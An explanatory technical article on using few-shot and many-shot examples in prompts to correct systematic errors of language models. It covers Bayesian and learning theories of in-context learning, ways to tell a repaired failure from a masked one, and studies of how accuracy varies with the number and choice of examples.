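# Few-shot and many-shot prompting as a remedy for systematic failures of language models

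## What few-shot prompting is, and what it means to fix a failure

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the question a user sends a language model. The model tends to answer the new question in the same way as the examples. The method is cheap because it requires no retraining. People mostly use it to show what kind of answer they want, but they also use it as a remedy when a model keeps getting one type of question wrong in the same way and a few solved examples seem to correct it. Sometimes the examples do correct the fault, but at other times the score rises while the fault remains, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

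### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a very large collection of human writing well. To answer a prompt, which is the text the user supplies, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

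A model with only this training is a base model. It continues documents, so it answers a question only if an answer is the likely continuation. Given one exam question, it may well write another, since exam questions tend to come in lists. Developers therefore usually train the model further, on instructions paired with good responses or on human ratings of its output, to produce an instruction-tuned model. The distinction is not sharp, because base models already adapt to instructions to some degree, as *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out. Instruction tuning also doesn't fix every failure. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task was to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing errors. Larger models tended to correct the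 errors, and the trend was stronger in two model series that had gone through this further training.

Here is a prompt with no examples, which people in the field call zero-shot:

```
Translate English to French.
goodbye ->
```

And here is the same prompt with three, adapted from one that Lampinen and colleagues use:

```
Translate English to French.
hello -> bonjour
thank you -> merci
cheese -> fromage
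goodbye ->
```

A base model could continue the first prompt with "au revoir", but also with a dictionary entry or another instruction. In the second prompt the pattern has already occurred three times, and the French for "goodbye" is by far the most likely continuation. In-context learning is this kind of change in a model's behaviour, which examples in the prompt cause without changing the model's weights. (Lampinen and colleagues use the term more widely, for any use of earlier text that improves later predictions, even working out what a pronoun refers to.) Each solved pair is an example, or "shot", and a k-shot prompt contains k of them. Few-shot means anything from one to a few dozen examples. Many-shot means hundreds or more, which became practical once models could take in much longer prompts.

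The method became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. The usual way to adapt a model at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training, typically on thousands of examples of one task. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt, about as many as GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens allowed. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Their explanation is that nothing in the passage itself showed that it ended after one word, so the model also assigned probability to longer continuations that were good English. Several fill-in-the-blank examples made the requirement clear, but one apparently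 did not.

The same format made the smallest model in the series worse by almost 20%. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one it learned in training. They thought the answer varied by task, and that GPT-3 must have learned to translate in training but may have learned to unscramble words from the examples.

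### Errors that have a pattern

A systematic failure is an error that recurs across a definable class of inputs and in a predictable direction. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, distinguishes systematic errors from random ones by their cause. Systematic errors share a cause, so a single fix can correct many of them. Random errors, such as those from novel misspellings or very rare contexts, have no common cause, and special rules for each tend to break something else. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding failures automatically, likewise defines a failure mode as a set of failures with a common mechanism. This is stricter than requiring a common subject, so six wrong answers about geography with six different causes would not count as a failure mode.

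One way to separate systematic errors from random ones is to ask a model the same question several times, since only the systematic errors persist across its answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that failures cluster heavily on a small share of inputs, and that taking more samples per input makes these clusters stand out further by filtering out random errors.

The clearest sign of a systematic failure is accuracy below chance. Random guessing on 100 questions with two options gets about 50 right, and it gets 20 or fewer right less than once in a billion tries. If a model gets only 20 right, reversing its answers would give a score of 80. So the model has picked up information relevant to the right answer, but it is following a wrong rule.

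McKenzie and colleagues found several rules of this sort. In one task, the model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between 94000 and 93786.33. Small models guessed, but many larger ones consistently chose 93786.33, which is the number rounded to two decimal places. McKenzie and colleagues call rounding to decimal places, the easier task, a distractor task. They explain the decline by saying that a small model can do neither task, while a larger one can do the distractor but not yet the intended task. They give the same explanation for models that complete "A beagle is not a type of…" with "dog".

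The wrong rule may be very crude, such as a bias towards one word. In another of the contest's tasks, on a form of logical inference, the right answer to every question was "Yes", and models typically scored close to 100% or close to 0%. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the one-sided answers, since a bias towards one word affects every question in the same way. A test set needs a balance of right answers before a low score is good evidence about reasoning. A respectable average can also hide a systematic failure that affects only some of the test inputs.

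### Repair, elicitation and masking

Adding examples to a prompt can raise a model's score by repairing a failure or only masking it. The failure is repaired if the model is now right across the whole class of inputs, including ones unlike the examples, and makes no new errors elsewhere. If the score on the tested inputs has risen but the error remains and can reappear when the inputs change, the examples have only masked the failure.

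Elicitation means that the examples brought out an ability the model already had but was not using, as probably happened with GPT-3 on LAMBADA. The term describes where the right answers come from, so it is compatible with repair. While the examples are in the prompt, the model may be right on every input anyone tries, which is repair in the full sense for that prompt. But the weights have not changed, so the failure returns when the examples are removed. This hardly matters to a company that sends the examples with every request, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to say that the model itself no longer has the fault.

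According to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), a solved example can dislodge a wrong rule because the real task and the distractor task give different answers on it, so the printed answer counts against the distractor. This argument holds only if the answers differ, and in many examples they don't. In a case from Tong, Zeng and Zhang's *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), the pair (0, 0) with the answer 0 fits addition, subtraction and multiplication equally well, so even a thousand copies of it would not show which operation was meant. Theories that treat examples as evidence about the task make this precise.

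Tong and colleagues also tried it on a real model from the Qwen family, with 235 billion parameters. The model had to name the sport that their benchmark paired with a given country. Some examples were ambiguous because they fit several rules, while others fit only one.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, ambiguous examples | Accuracy, identifying examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
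| 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% |

In this small experiment, which had ten pairs of each kind to draw on, two good examples worked better than eight poor ones. The identifying examples also worked better on a companion task, naming a person connected with a company, but this model's accuracy with them fell from 94.0% with two examples to 84.5% with eight. Still, it seems clear that the choice of examples can matter more than the number.

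### A worked case, with invented numbers

A fix for a model's errors on negated questions can go wrong even when the model then scores well on those questions. Suppose a model answers 100 affirmative questions, such as "Is it true that a beagle is a dog?", and 100 negated ones, such as "Is it true that a beagle is not a dog?" It gets 95 of the affirmative questions and 20 of the negated ones right, about what one would expect if it mostly skipped the word "not". Then someone adds five negated questions with correct answers to the prompt, and the negated score rises to 90. The affirmative score could stay near 95, or it could fall.

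| | Negated, of 100 | Affirmative, of 100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20 | 95 | 57.5% |
| Five examples, affirmative score falls | 90 | 30 | 60% |
| Five examples, affirmative score holds | 90 | 95 | 92.5% |

If the affirmative score falls to 30, the model still ignores the "not" and has only learned to give the opposite of its usual answer. Overall accuracy has changed by two and a half points, and most of the errors have moved from the negated questions to the affirmative ones. If the affirmative score stays at 95, the model is taking the negation into account. A tester might naturally run only the negated questions, since those are the ones that failed, but would then see a score of 90 in both cases and conclude each time that the failure was fixed.

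The five examples cannot settle the matter either, because "read the negation" and "say the opposite" give the same answer on all of them. One affirmative example in the prompt would separate the two rules. (Real models have been less obliging about negation, and examples made some of them worse.)

### Four checks

The most informative check is to test on inputs unlike the examples. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) makes this check exact. It uses two rules, h₁ and h₂, that each label any input x as 0 or 1. The examples are inputs on which the rules agree, so the label is y = h₁(x) = h₂(x). The test uses only inputs where h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). The share of test answers that match h₁ shows which rule the model took from the examples, and 50% means no preference.

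In one prompt used by Si and colleagues, every review labelled 1 was a positive review of a film and every review labelled 0 was a negative review of a restaurant, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The label a model gives to a positive restaurant review shows which rule it is following. The study used 16 examples per prompt and 1,200 test inputs. Excluding the sentiment tasks, where both models tested already strongly favoured sentiment, the base version of GPT-3 followed the intended rule 39.5% of the time on average, and an instruction-tuned version did so 59.1% of the time. The base model more often followed some surface feature, such as how many words two sentences shared. A feature that gives the right answer on the examples but isn't the intended rule is called a shortcut.

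A model can pick up a shortcut even from examples that are all correct. In a contest task called Hindsight Neglect, McKenzie and colleagues gave models ten correctly answered questions about whether a bet had been a good decision. In all ten, good bets had won and bad bets had lost, so the outcome alone gave the right answer. The test question then described a bet that won despite a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of gaining 5. Its average value was 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.70 dollars. Many larger models answered that it was a good decision and scored below chance. The same shortcut would have scored nearly full marks if the test bets had resembled the examples. Those models are old now, and by 2025 most of the models in a re-test were close to perfect on this task.

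The underlying problem did not go away with them, though. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), the source of that re-test, also describes an experiment on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The models predicted students' grades after seeing examples from one group. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the test students came from the same group and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another, even though students who studied more tended to get lower grades in every group. Longer reasoning, from 100 up to 20,000 tokens, made no difference.

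A second check covers inputs the model already handled correctly, such as the affirmative questions in the invented case. It is easy to forget because nobody complained about those inputs, but it catches damage that the first check can miss. A thousand new negated questions, whatever their subject or style, would not reveal that a model had merely learned to say the opposite.

Changing the labels in the examples tests what the examples contribute. Suppose the five negated questions in the prompt are given wrong answers. If the model still gets 90 of the 100 negated test questions right, it cannot have learned the rule from those answers. The examples must have triggered an ability it already had, which is good evidence of elicitation. Lampinen and colleagues interpret earlier experiments with random answers this way, as models recovering a task from training. If the score collapses, the model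 was relying on the answers in the prompt. Neither result distinguishes repair from masking, because a model can learn a shortcut from the labels just as well as it can learn the intended rule.

The last check is to remove the examples again. Since the weights haven't changed, the old failure should return, and in the invented case the negated score should fall back to 20. This check is useful because people who add examples often reword the question in the same edit, and either change could then explain the rise. The LAMBADA result has the same weakness. Brown and colleagues formatted the prompt without examples differently from the prompts with them, so the blank at the end of the sentence may account for some of the ten-point gain, along with the examples.

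## Theories of why examples change the answer

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its examples or recognised tasks from its training, and most later theories lean towards one of these explanations. In the Bayesian account, a model picks up many tasks in training and the examples in a prompt select among them. In the learning accounts, the model works out a rule from the examples while it processes the prompt. Examples could therefore fix a systematic failure caused by a missing rule if the model learns from them, but not if they only select among rules it already has.

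### Examples as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to prompts. A document tends to keep to one concept. A short biography, for instance, goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict the next word better by inferring from the earlier sentences what kind of document it is. A list of names with nationalities ("Albert Einstein was German", and so on) isn't a natural biography, but every line fits the step from name to nationality, so the same inference still leads to "Polish" after "Marie Curie was".

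The model's prediction is then an average over tasks:

```
P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, question) × P(task | prompt)
```

The first factor is the probability of the answer if that task is the right one. The second, which the examples change, is the weight on the task after the network has seen the examples. The network does not have to compute the sum explicitly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, training on many tasks pushes a network towards the same predictions without an explicit list of prior probabilities.

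With only two tasks, an intended one and a distractor, the arithmetic is short:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × r^k
```

The prior odds are the odds of the intended task against the distractor before any examples, and the posterior odds are the same odds after k examples. The likelihood ratio r is how many times more probable one example is under the intended task than under the distractor. Raising r to the power k assumes that the examples are independent and equally informative.

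Suppose the intended task starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and r is 4, as it would be if each example's answer had probability 0.8 under the intended task and 0.2 under the distractor. Three examples multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives odds of 64 to 99, or a probability of 64/163 (about 39%).

| Examples | Odds for the intended task | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |
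| 3 | 64 to 99 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 99 | 0.9999 |

Every example, including the fourth, multiplies the odds by four, but the probability changes most when the odds are near even. Someone who stopped at three examples would therefore probably conclude that the method doesn't work, while someone who tried five would conclude that it does.

Examples have no effect in two cases. If the prior weight on the intended task is zero, the posterior weight is also zero, whatever the examples are. If an example is equally probable under both tasks, r is 1, and adding more such examples leaves the relative weights of the tasks unchanged. The pair (0, 0) from Tong and colleagues and the ten bets in Hindsight Neglect are examples of the second kind.

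### What the proofs assume

In a real prompt, r differs from one example to the next, and the average of its logarithm over many examples determines the outcome. When the examples are drawn from the intended task, this average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that task and its rival, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that the likelihood of a rival task, relative to the intended one, shrinks exponentially in the number of examples and in this divergence. This was the first guarantee for a finite number of examples, since Xie and colleagues had covered only the limit of infinitely many.

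The guarantee holds only if every task has a prior probability above some fixed minimum and the tasks differ enough from each other. Every token must also have some minimum probability under every task, because the joins between examples in a prompt produce sequences that no ordinary document has, such as "German" followed directly by "Mahatma Gandhi". If a task gave such a join zero probability, the prompt would rule that task out. Xie and colleagues similarly require the information in each example to outweigh the noise from the joins. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins. The evidence can come from the questions as well as the answers, and the proof by Wies and colleagues holds even if the labels are flipped at random. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

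Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on small models they trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models failed on prompts from other concepts, as the zero-prior case would suggest. However, putting the same four examples in a different order changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which fits the simple formula badly because a product of ratios is the same in any order.

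### Scaling laws for the number of examples

If the Bayesian account is right, it should predict the whole curve of performance against number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a curve. Here p(n) is the average probability that the model gives to the correct next example after n examples:

```
         ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kn+1)
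p(n)  =  --------------------------------
         ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kn)   + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kn)
```

- ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior weights on the intended task and on its competitors.
- P⁺ is the probability of a correct example under the intended task, and P⁻ its probability under the competitors.
- K is the efficiency, which allows one example to count as more or less than one unit of evidence.

The fraction is the average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two sides. With the earlier invented numbers (priors of 0.01 and 0.99, P⁺ of 0.8, P⁻ of 0.2 and K of 1), p(n) is 0.21 with no examples, 0.44 with three, 0.75 with five and 0.80 from ten onward. It cannot exceed P⁺, because examples can make the model certain about which task it faces without making it better at that task.

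Arora and colleagues fitted the law to small models trained on the same kind of artificial text as Xie and colleagues had used. The law's typical error, as a share of the average value, was 2.8%, against about 2.7% for three rival curves with no Bayesian derivation. It extrapolated better than they did. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the error was 4.9% for the Bayesian law and between 6.2% and 11.4% for the others. The fitted parameters were also plausible, since the priors came out roughly equal, as in the training data, and K rose with the length of the examples.

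The results for real models were less clear. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law and 16.0% to 16.8% for its rivals. These averages pool two sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions with several tests of behaviour. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with Bayesian models but do not prove that language models are Bayesian. That seems right, because an S-shaped curve is easy to fit and many processes produce one.

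There is also evidence that the simple formula overrates later examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a version in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples N:

```
log posterior odds = b + γ N^(1−α)
```

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is the discount. If α is 0, this reduces to the simple formula. The intended task overtakes its rival at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). In the invented case, this happens at the fourth example without a discount and at the eleventh if α is 0.5. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The formula also described a sentiment task in which they had swapped the meanings of the labels.

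A more basic objection is that language models appear to lack a kind of consistency that Bayesian prediction requires. If a Bayesian predictor generates the next example from its own probabilities and adds it to the prompt, its later predictions may shift in either direction, but the average shift should be zero because the example adds no information about the world. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models as a source of prior knowledge for statistical models, reports earlier evidence that language models violate it, so "Bayesian" is at best an approximate description of what they do.

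### Learning a rule from the prompt

The case that models really learn from the examples in a prompt begins with models that have never seen text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only on lists of numbers. Each prompt had its own hidden rule, a set of 20 weights. Each example had 20 input numbers and one output, the sum of the inputs after each was multiplied by its weight. The model had to predict the output for 20 new inputs.

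Twenty examples are just enough to determine 20 unknown weights exactly. Given 20, the model trained by Garg and colleagues had an average error of 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Given 40, its error was 0.0006. The model had evidently learned a general method for finding weights. It had not memorised the rules, since even the closest of the 32 million used in training would have left an error of about 0.2. It did about as well when trained on only 10,000 different rules, though the closest of those would have left an error of about 0.5. It also did reasonably well when the test question came from a different region than the examples.

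Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed what that method might be. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network: measure the error on some data, then change the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. For a linear rule that starts with all its weights at zero, one step on N examples leads to this prediction for a new input x:

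```
prediction = (η / N) × sum over examples of  yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)
```

The step size is η, and xᵢ · x measures how well the input of example i matches the new input. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a step size of 0.4, and the new input 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double it". An attention layer, the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, also computes a sum of earlier values weighted by how well they match the current input. So one layer of a simplified attention can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does, without changing the network's weights. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this and trained such layers on regression problems, where the layers made nearly the same predictions as gradient descent.

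They expected the result to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and others dispute even the part about regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which also accounts for how the slope of the error changes and so needs fewer steps. In both accounts the model fits a rule to the examples, which matters more for a systematic failure than which algorithm it uses.

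### Task recognition and task learning

Language models could do both things, and Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure them separately. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the look of the questions and the set of possible answers. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from questions to answers. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, and prepared the examples in three ways:

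| Version | Labels in the examples | Ability it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Both |
| Random | Drawn at random from the usual labels | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Correct, but with numbers in place of words such as "positive", and no instructions | Learning |

With random labels, even the smallest models beat chance, in one case by about ten points with eight examples, but accuracy stayed flat with larger models or more examples. With abstract labels, small models gained nothing from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well on abstract labels as on ordinary ones. The gains were smaller on a harder task, judging whether one sentence implies another.

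Recognition and learning are harder to separate than the table suggests. A model could solve the abstract version by recognising a sentiment task and then matching "0" to "negative", which takes very little learning. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the two abilities are distinct. It found that they compete during training, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

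In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) use one Bayesian model to explain both how a language model recognises a familiar task and how it learns a new one. They assume that training tasks fall into groups, each made up of similar tasks clustered around a centre. Examples in the prompt change the weight given to each group and shift each group's centre towards the rule the examples follow. When there are few examples, the change in weights has the larger effect, so the model mainly recognises a familiar task. The shift has the larger effect when there are many, and the model can then fit a rule that was not in its training data.

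This may explain why the first examples sometimes do harm. A few examples may select the wrong group, which raises the error rate until there are enough of them for the shift to correct it. GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA followed this pattern, dipping with one example and rising with several. Xie and colleagues saw the same dip in their artificial data but attributed it to the unfamiliar format of the prompt. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a bad result with one or two examples is a poor reason to give up. Lin and Lee also predicted that wrongly labelled examples would help at first and hurt later, once the model began to fit the labels, and they observed this in several language models.

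### From toy models to language models

Much of this evidence comes from small networks trained on invented functions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes a rich body of theory on linear regression and closely related problems. In these settings, researchers know every task in the training data and can compute the best possible prediction, so they can say exactly how the network falls short.

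Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this control to test whether a model can solve tasks outside its training data. They trained transformers on regression problems with 8 unknown weights and varied the number of distinct problems in the training data. With up to about 64 problems, the network behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only those problems, and it did badly on new ones. With more problems, its predictions began to differ from that predictor's. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 problems, further training on the same problems brought the network closer to a general method that is optimal for any weights.

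A network with varied enough training acts as if its prior covered tasks it has never seen, so a task's absence from the training data doesn't necessarily mean it has no prior weight. The models of Xie and colleagues may have failed on new concepts because they had seen only five. A language model has seen far more, but nobody has a list of its training tasks, and a count of regression problems can't be converted into a count of tasks in text.

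A toy experiment can show that a transformer is capable of learning a rule from its input, but not that training on ordinary text produces this ability. Garg and colleagues trained their network on prompts in exactly the format of the test. Wies and colleagues object that such experiments do not address the central question of why a model trained on ordinary documents can use a prompt that looks nothing like them.

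*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested both kinds of model and shows how far apart they can be. It treats an instruction as a prior and measures its value as the number of examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. Small networks trained on the paper's regression problems came close to a perfect Bayesian predictor. In the worst case, an instruction was worth 14.3 examples to the network and 16.1 to the predictor.

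The experiment with language models used a simpler problem. The prompt listed a few numbers scattered around a hidden average with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next one. An extra sentence placed the average near a stated value, with a standard deviation of 10, which made it as precise as (60/10)² = 36 examples. That sentence helped an ideal predictor as much as 34.6 examples would. Without written reasoning, none of the language models gained a third as much. With reasoning, four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as well as the ideal predictor.

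This counts against the idea that language models weigh all evidence correctly in a single pass. It is weaker evidence about whether models recognise tasks from training, because the prior was a number in the prompt and the models could work out the answer in writing.

### What the theories predict for a systematic failure

On the Bayesian account, the number of examples needed depends on two quantities, how strongly the model favours the wrong rule and how clearly each example counts against it. The intended task becomes the likelier one when rᵏ exceeds the prior odds against it:

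| Likelihood ratio per example | Examples needed, odds 99 to 1 against | Examples needed, odds 9,999 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 23 |
| 1.1 | 49 | 97 |
| 1.01 | 462 | 926 |

The quality of the examples matters far more than the strength of the bias. Making the wrong rule a hundred times more entrenched only about doubles the number of examples needed, while using weak examples can raise it from four to several hundred. These figures are lower limits if evidence grows as slowly as Bigelow and colleagues found. An instruction can help by raising the prior, but it may be wrong or irrelevant, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend pairing any such instruction with examples so that the model can check it.

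If the model learns a rule from the examples, as the learning accounts hold, the number it needs should depend on how complex the rule is. Garg and colleagues' model needed about as many examples as there were unknown weights in the function it was learning, and its error kept falling after that. A simple correction might therefore take a handful of examples, while a rule with many exceptions might take hundreds.

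The accounts also differ on which examples help. If examples select a rule the model already has, the best ones are those for which the wrong rule gives a wrong answer, and a few are enough even if they are all alike. If the model learns the rule from the examples, they must also cover everything the rule depends on. If one of the 20 inputs were zero in every example, no number of examples would reveal its weight. Suppose the examples for a negation failure all use the word "not". A model that has recognised the task of reading negation should also handle "never" and "no", which would repair the failure. A model that has fitted a rule to these examples may handle only "not", and a test made up of "not" questions would not show the difference.

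Examples can fail completely for several reasons. They may fit the wrong rule as well as the right one, which better examples can fix. The model may give the intended task no weight, or it may recognise the task but do it badly, so that the ceiling P⁺ is low. In these last two cases, more examples of the same kind will not help if they only select among tasks the model already knows. Learning from the examples could still help, but Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it needs a large model and comes more slowly on harder tasks. All these problems produce the same flat curve, so the sensible first step is to try examples that rule out the suspected wrong rule. If the curve stays flat, the model probably lacks the ability.

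## How accuracy changes with the number of examples

Accuracy usually changes with the number of examples, but it seldom rises as smoothly as the Bayesian formula predicts. Some models improve a little with each example, some get nearly all of their improvement from the first, and some do best with none. Part of this variation comes from the models, but a surprising amount comes from how researchers choose the examples and score the answers.

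### From none to eight

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight solved examples in the prompt. They scored each model by macro F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each topic, it combines the share of articles the model assigned to that topic that belonged there with the share of the topic's articles that the model found. The topic scores are then averaged.

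| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

GPT-4o-mini follows the curve most people would expect, with a small dip at one example and then a climb. But its gain from zero to eight examples is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so a gain at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if the examples had no effect. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles. The jump in Llama 3.1 8B and the fall in Llama 3.3 70B are much too large to be explained by the choice of articles.

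The changes in accuracy could still be due to the choice of examples, because the study used one fixed set in one order. With four topics, a prompt with one, two or three examples leaves at least one topic without any. Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest with two examples, when at least half the topics had none, and partly recovered with five and eight. Dwivedi and Soni instead think that a few examples lead the model to reason about the articles, while a larger number returns it to short answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

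*Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tests this more directly, on a task with six classes. It compared a prompt with three examples, which left half of the classes without one, to a prompt with six, which could cover them all. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant in a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions and compares both prompts on the same ones. The sample was too small to show whether leaving out classes lowered accuracy.

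### Answers the scorer cannot read

Scores can also jump because the form of the answers changes. If a program has to find the label in the model's text, and counts an answer as wrong when it can't, then:

```
measured accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy on readable answers
```

A model that sorts 90% of articles correctly but gives a readable label only 60% of the time would score 54%. One example showing the expected format could raise its score to 90% without making the model any better at sorting articles.

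Dwivedi and Soni interpret the first jump in Llama 3.1 8B this way, and they suspect that malformed answers also contributed to the collapse at eight examples. This is plausible, especially since they cut every answer off at 20 tokens, which would penalise a model that gave an explanation before its answer. But they don't report how many of this model's answers were unreadable.

The paper does give figures for Llama 3.3 70B. Its first label-finding program failed on 19.5% of the model's answers with no examples and on 76% with five. The F1 score with five examples was 0.256. A second program reduced the failures to 2% and raised the score to 0.785. This correction of 0.53 is about twice the largest real drop in the model's curve. It is less clear why the first program failed, because the program as printed in the paper would have found the word "World" in the sentence the paper gives as an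 example of a failure.

It is safer to look up the probability that the model assigns to each permitted label and take the highest than to read an answer from free text. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) did this in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*. They tested five small instruction-tuned models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 0 to 15 examples drawn at random ten times.

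The curves were still erratic. On MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs with three possible labels, Phi-4-mini had an F1 score of 0.508 with no examples and 0.806 with fifteen, but its score collapsed in between. With one example, it put nearly every pair in the same class, and it did not begin to recover until it had more than five. Testing only three and five examples would have suggested that examples harm this model. Gemma 2, the largest of the five models, improved only slightly, from 0.799 to 0.809.

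### One example can help or hurt

Most studies average accuracy over several sets of examples, which can hide much of the variation between sets. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, drew 20 examples at random and measured accuracy after adding each one. They repeated this for 20 random orders of each of five draws, which gave 100 curves for every combination of model and dataset. They tested eight models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on eight datasets.

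On average, most of the improvement came within the first eight examples, after which accuracy levelled off. This agrees with the common advice to use four or eight. For individual orderings of the examples, however, accuracy kept rising and falling all the way to 20, and could peak at almost any number. The advice is therefore little help in choosing the number of examples for a particular prompt.

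In nearly all the models and datasets, a single example could also raise accuracy well above the zero-shot level or lower it well below, depending on the example. Earlier work had suggested that one example is better than none, even if its label is random.

The label of a single example also matters. Dikaios and colleagues found that most of their models did best when the example was a case of entailment, where the second sentence follows from the first. The exception was Mistral 7B, where the label had no significant effect. A single example seems to change which answers a model prefers overall. For Llama 3.2 3B on MNLI, the share of answers that would have had to change class to match the true proportions rose from 26% with no examples to 61% with one example of the least helpful label.

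Adding more examples can improve one measure of performance but not another. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models rated how hard texts were to read. The correlation between their ratings and the true levels rose from 0.603 to 0.646 with one example per level, then slipped to 0.640 and 0.634 as the number grew. Exact accuracy kept rising, so the later examples helped the models pick the right level but not rank the texts. The correlation also fell at every step on the collection with the longest documents and rose at every step on the one with the shortest, which suggests that length itself hurts performance.

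### From tens to thousands

GPT-3 accepted only short prompts, so early studies used no more than a few dozen examples. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, credit *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) with the first systematic study of prompts containing hundreds of examples. That study used one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested many kinds of task besides classification. Performance generally improved with more examples, according to the summary of the study in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024).

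Agarwal and colleagues also introduced reinforced in-context learning, which spares people from writing hundreds of worked solutions. The model writes its own reasoning for questions with known answers, and only the reasoning that reached the right answer goes into the prompt.

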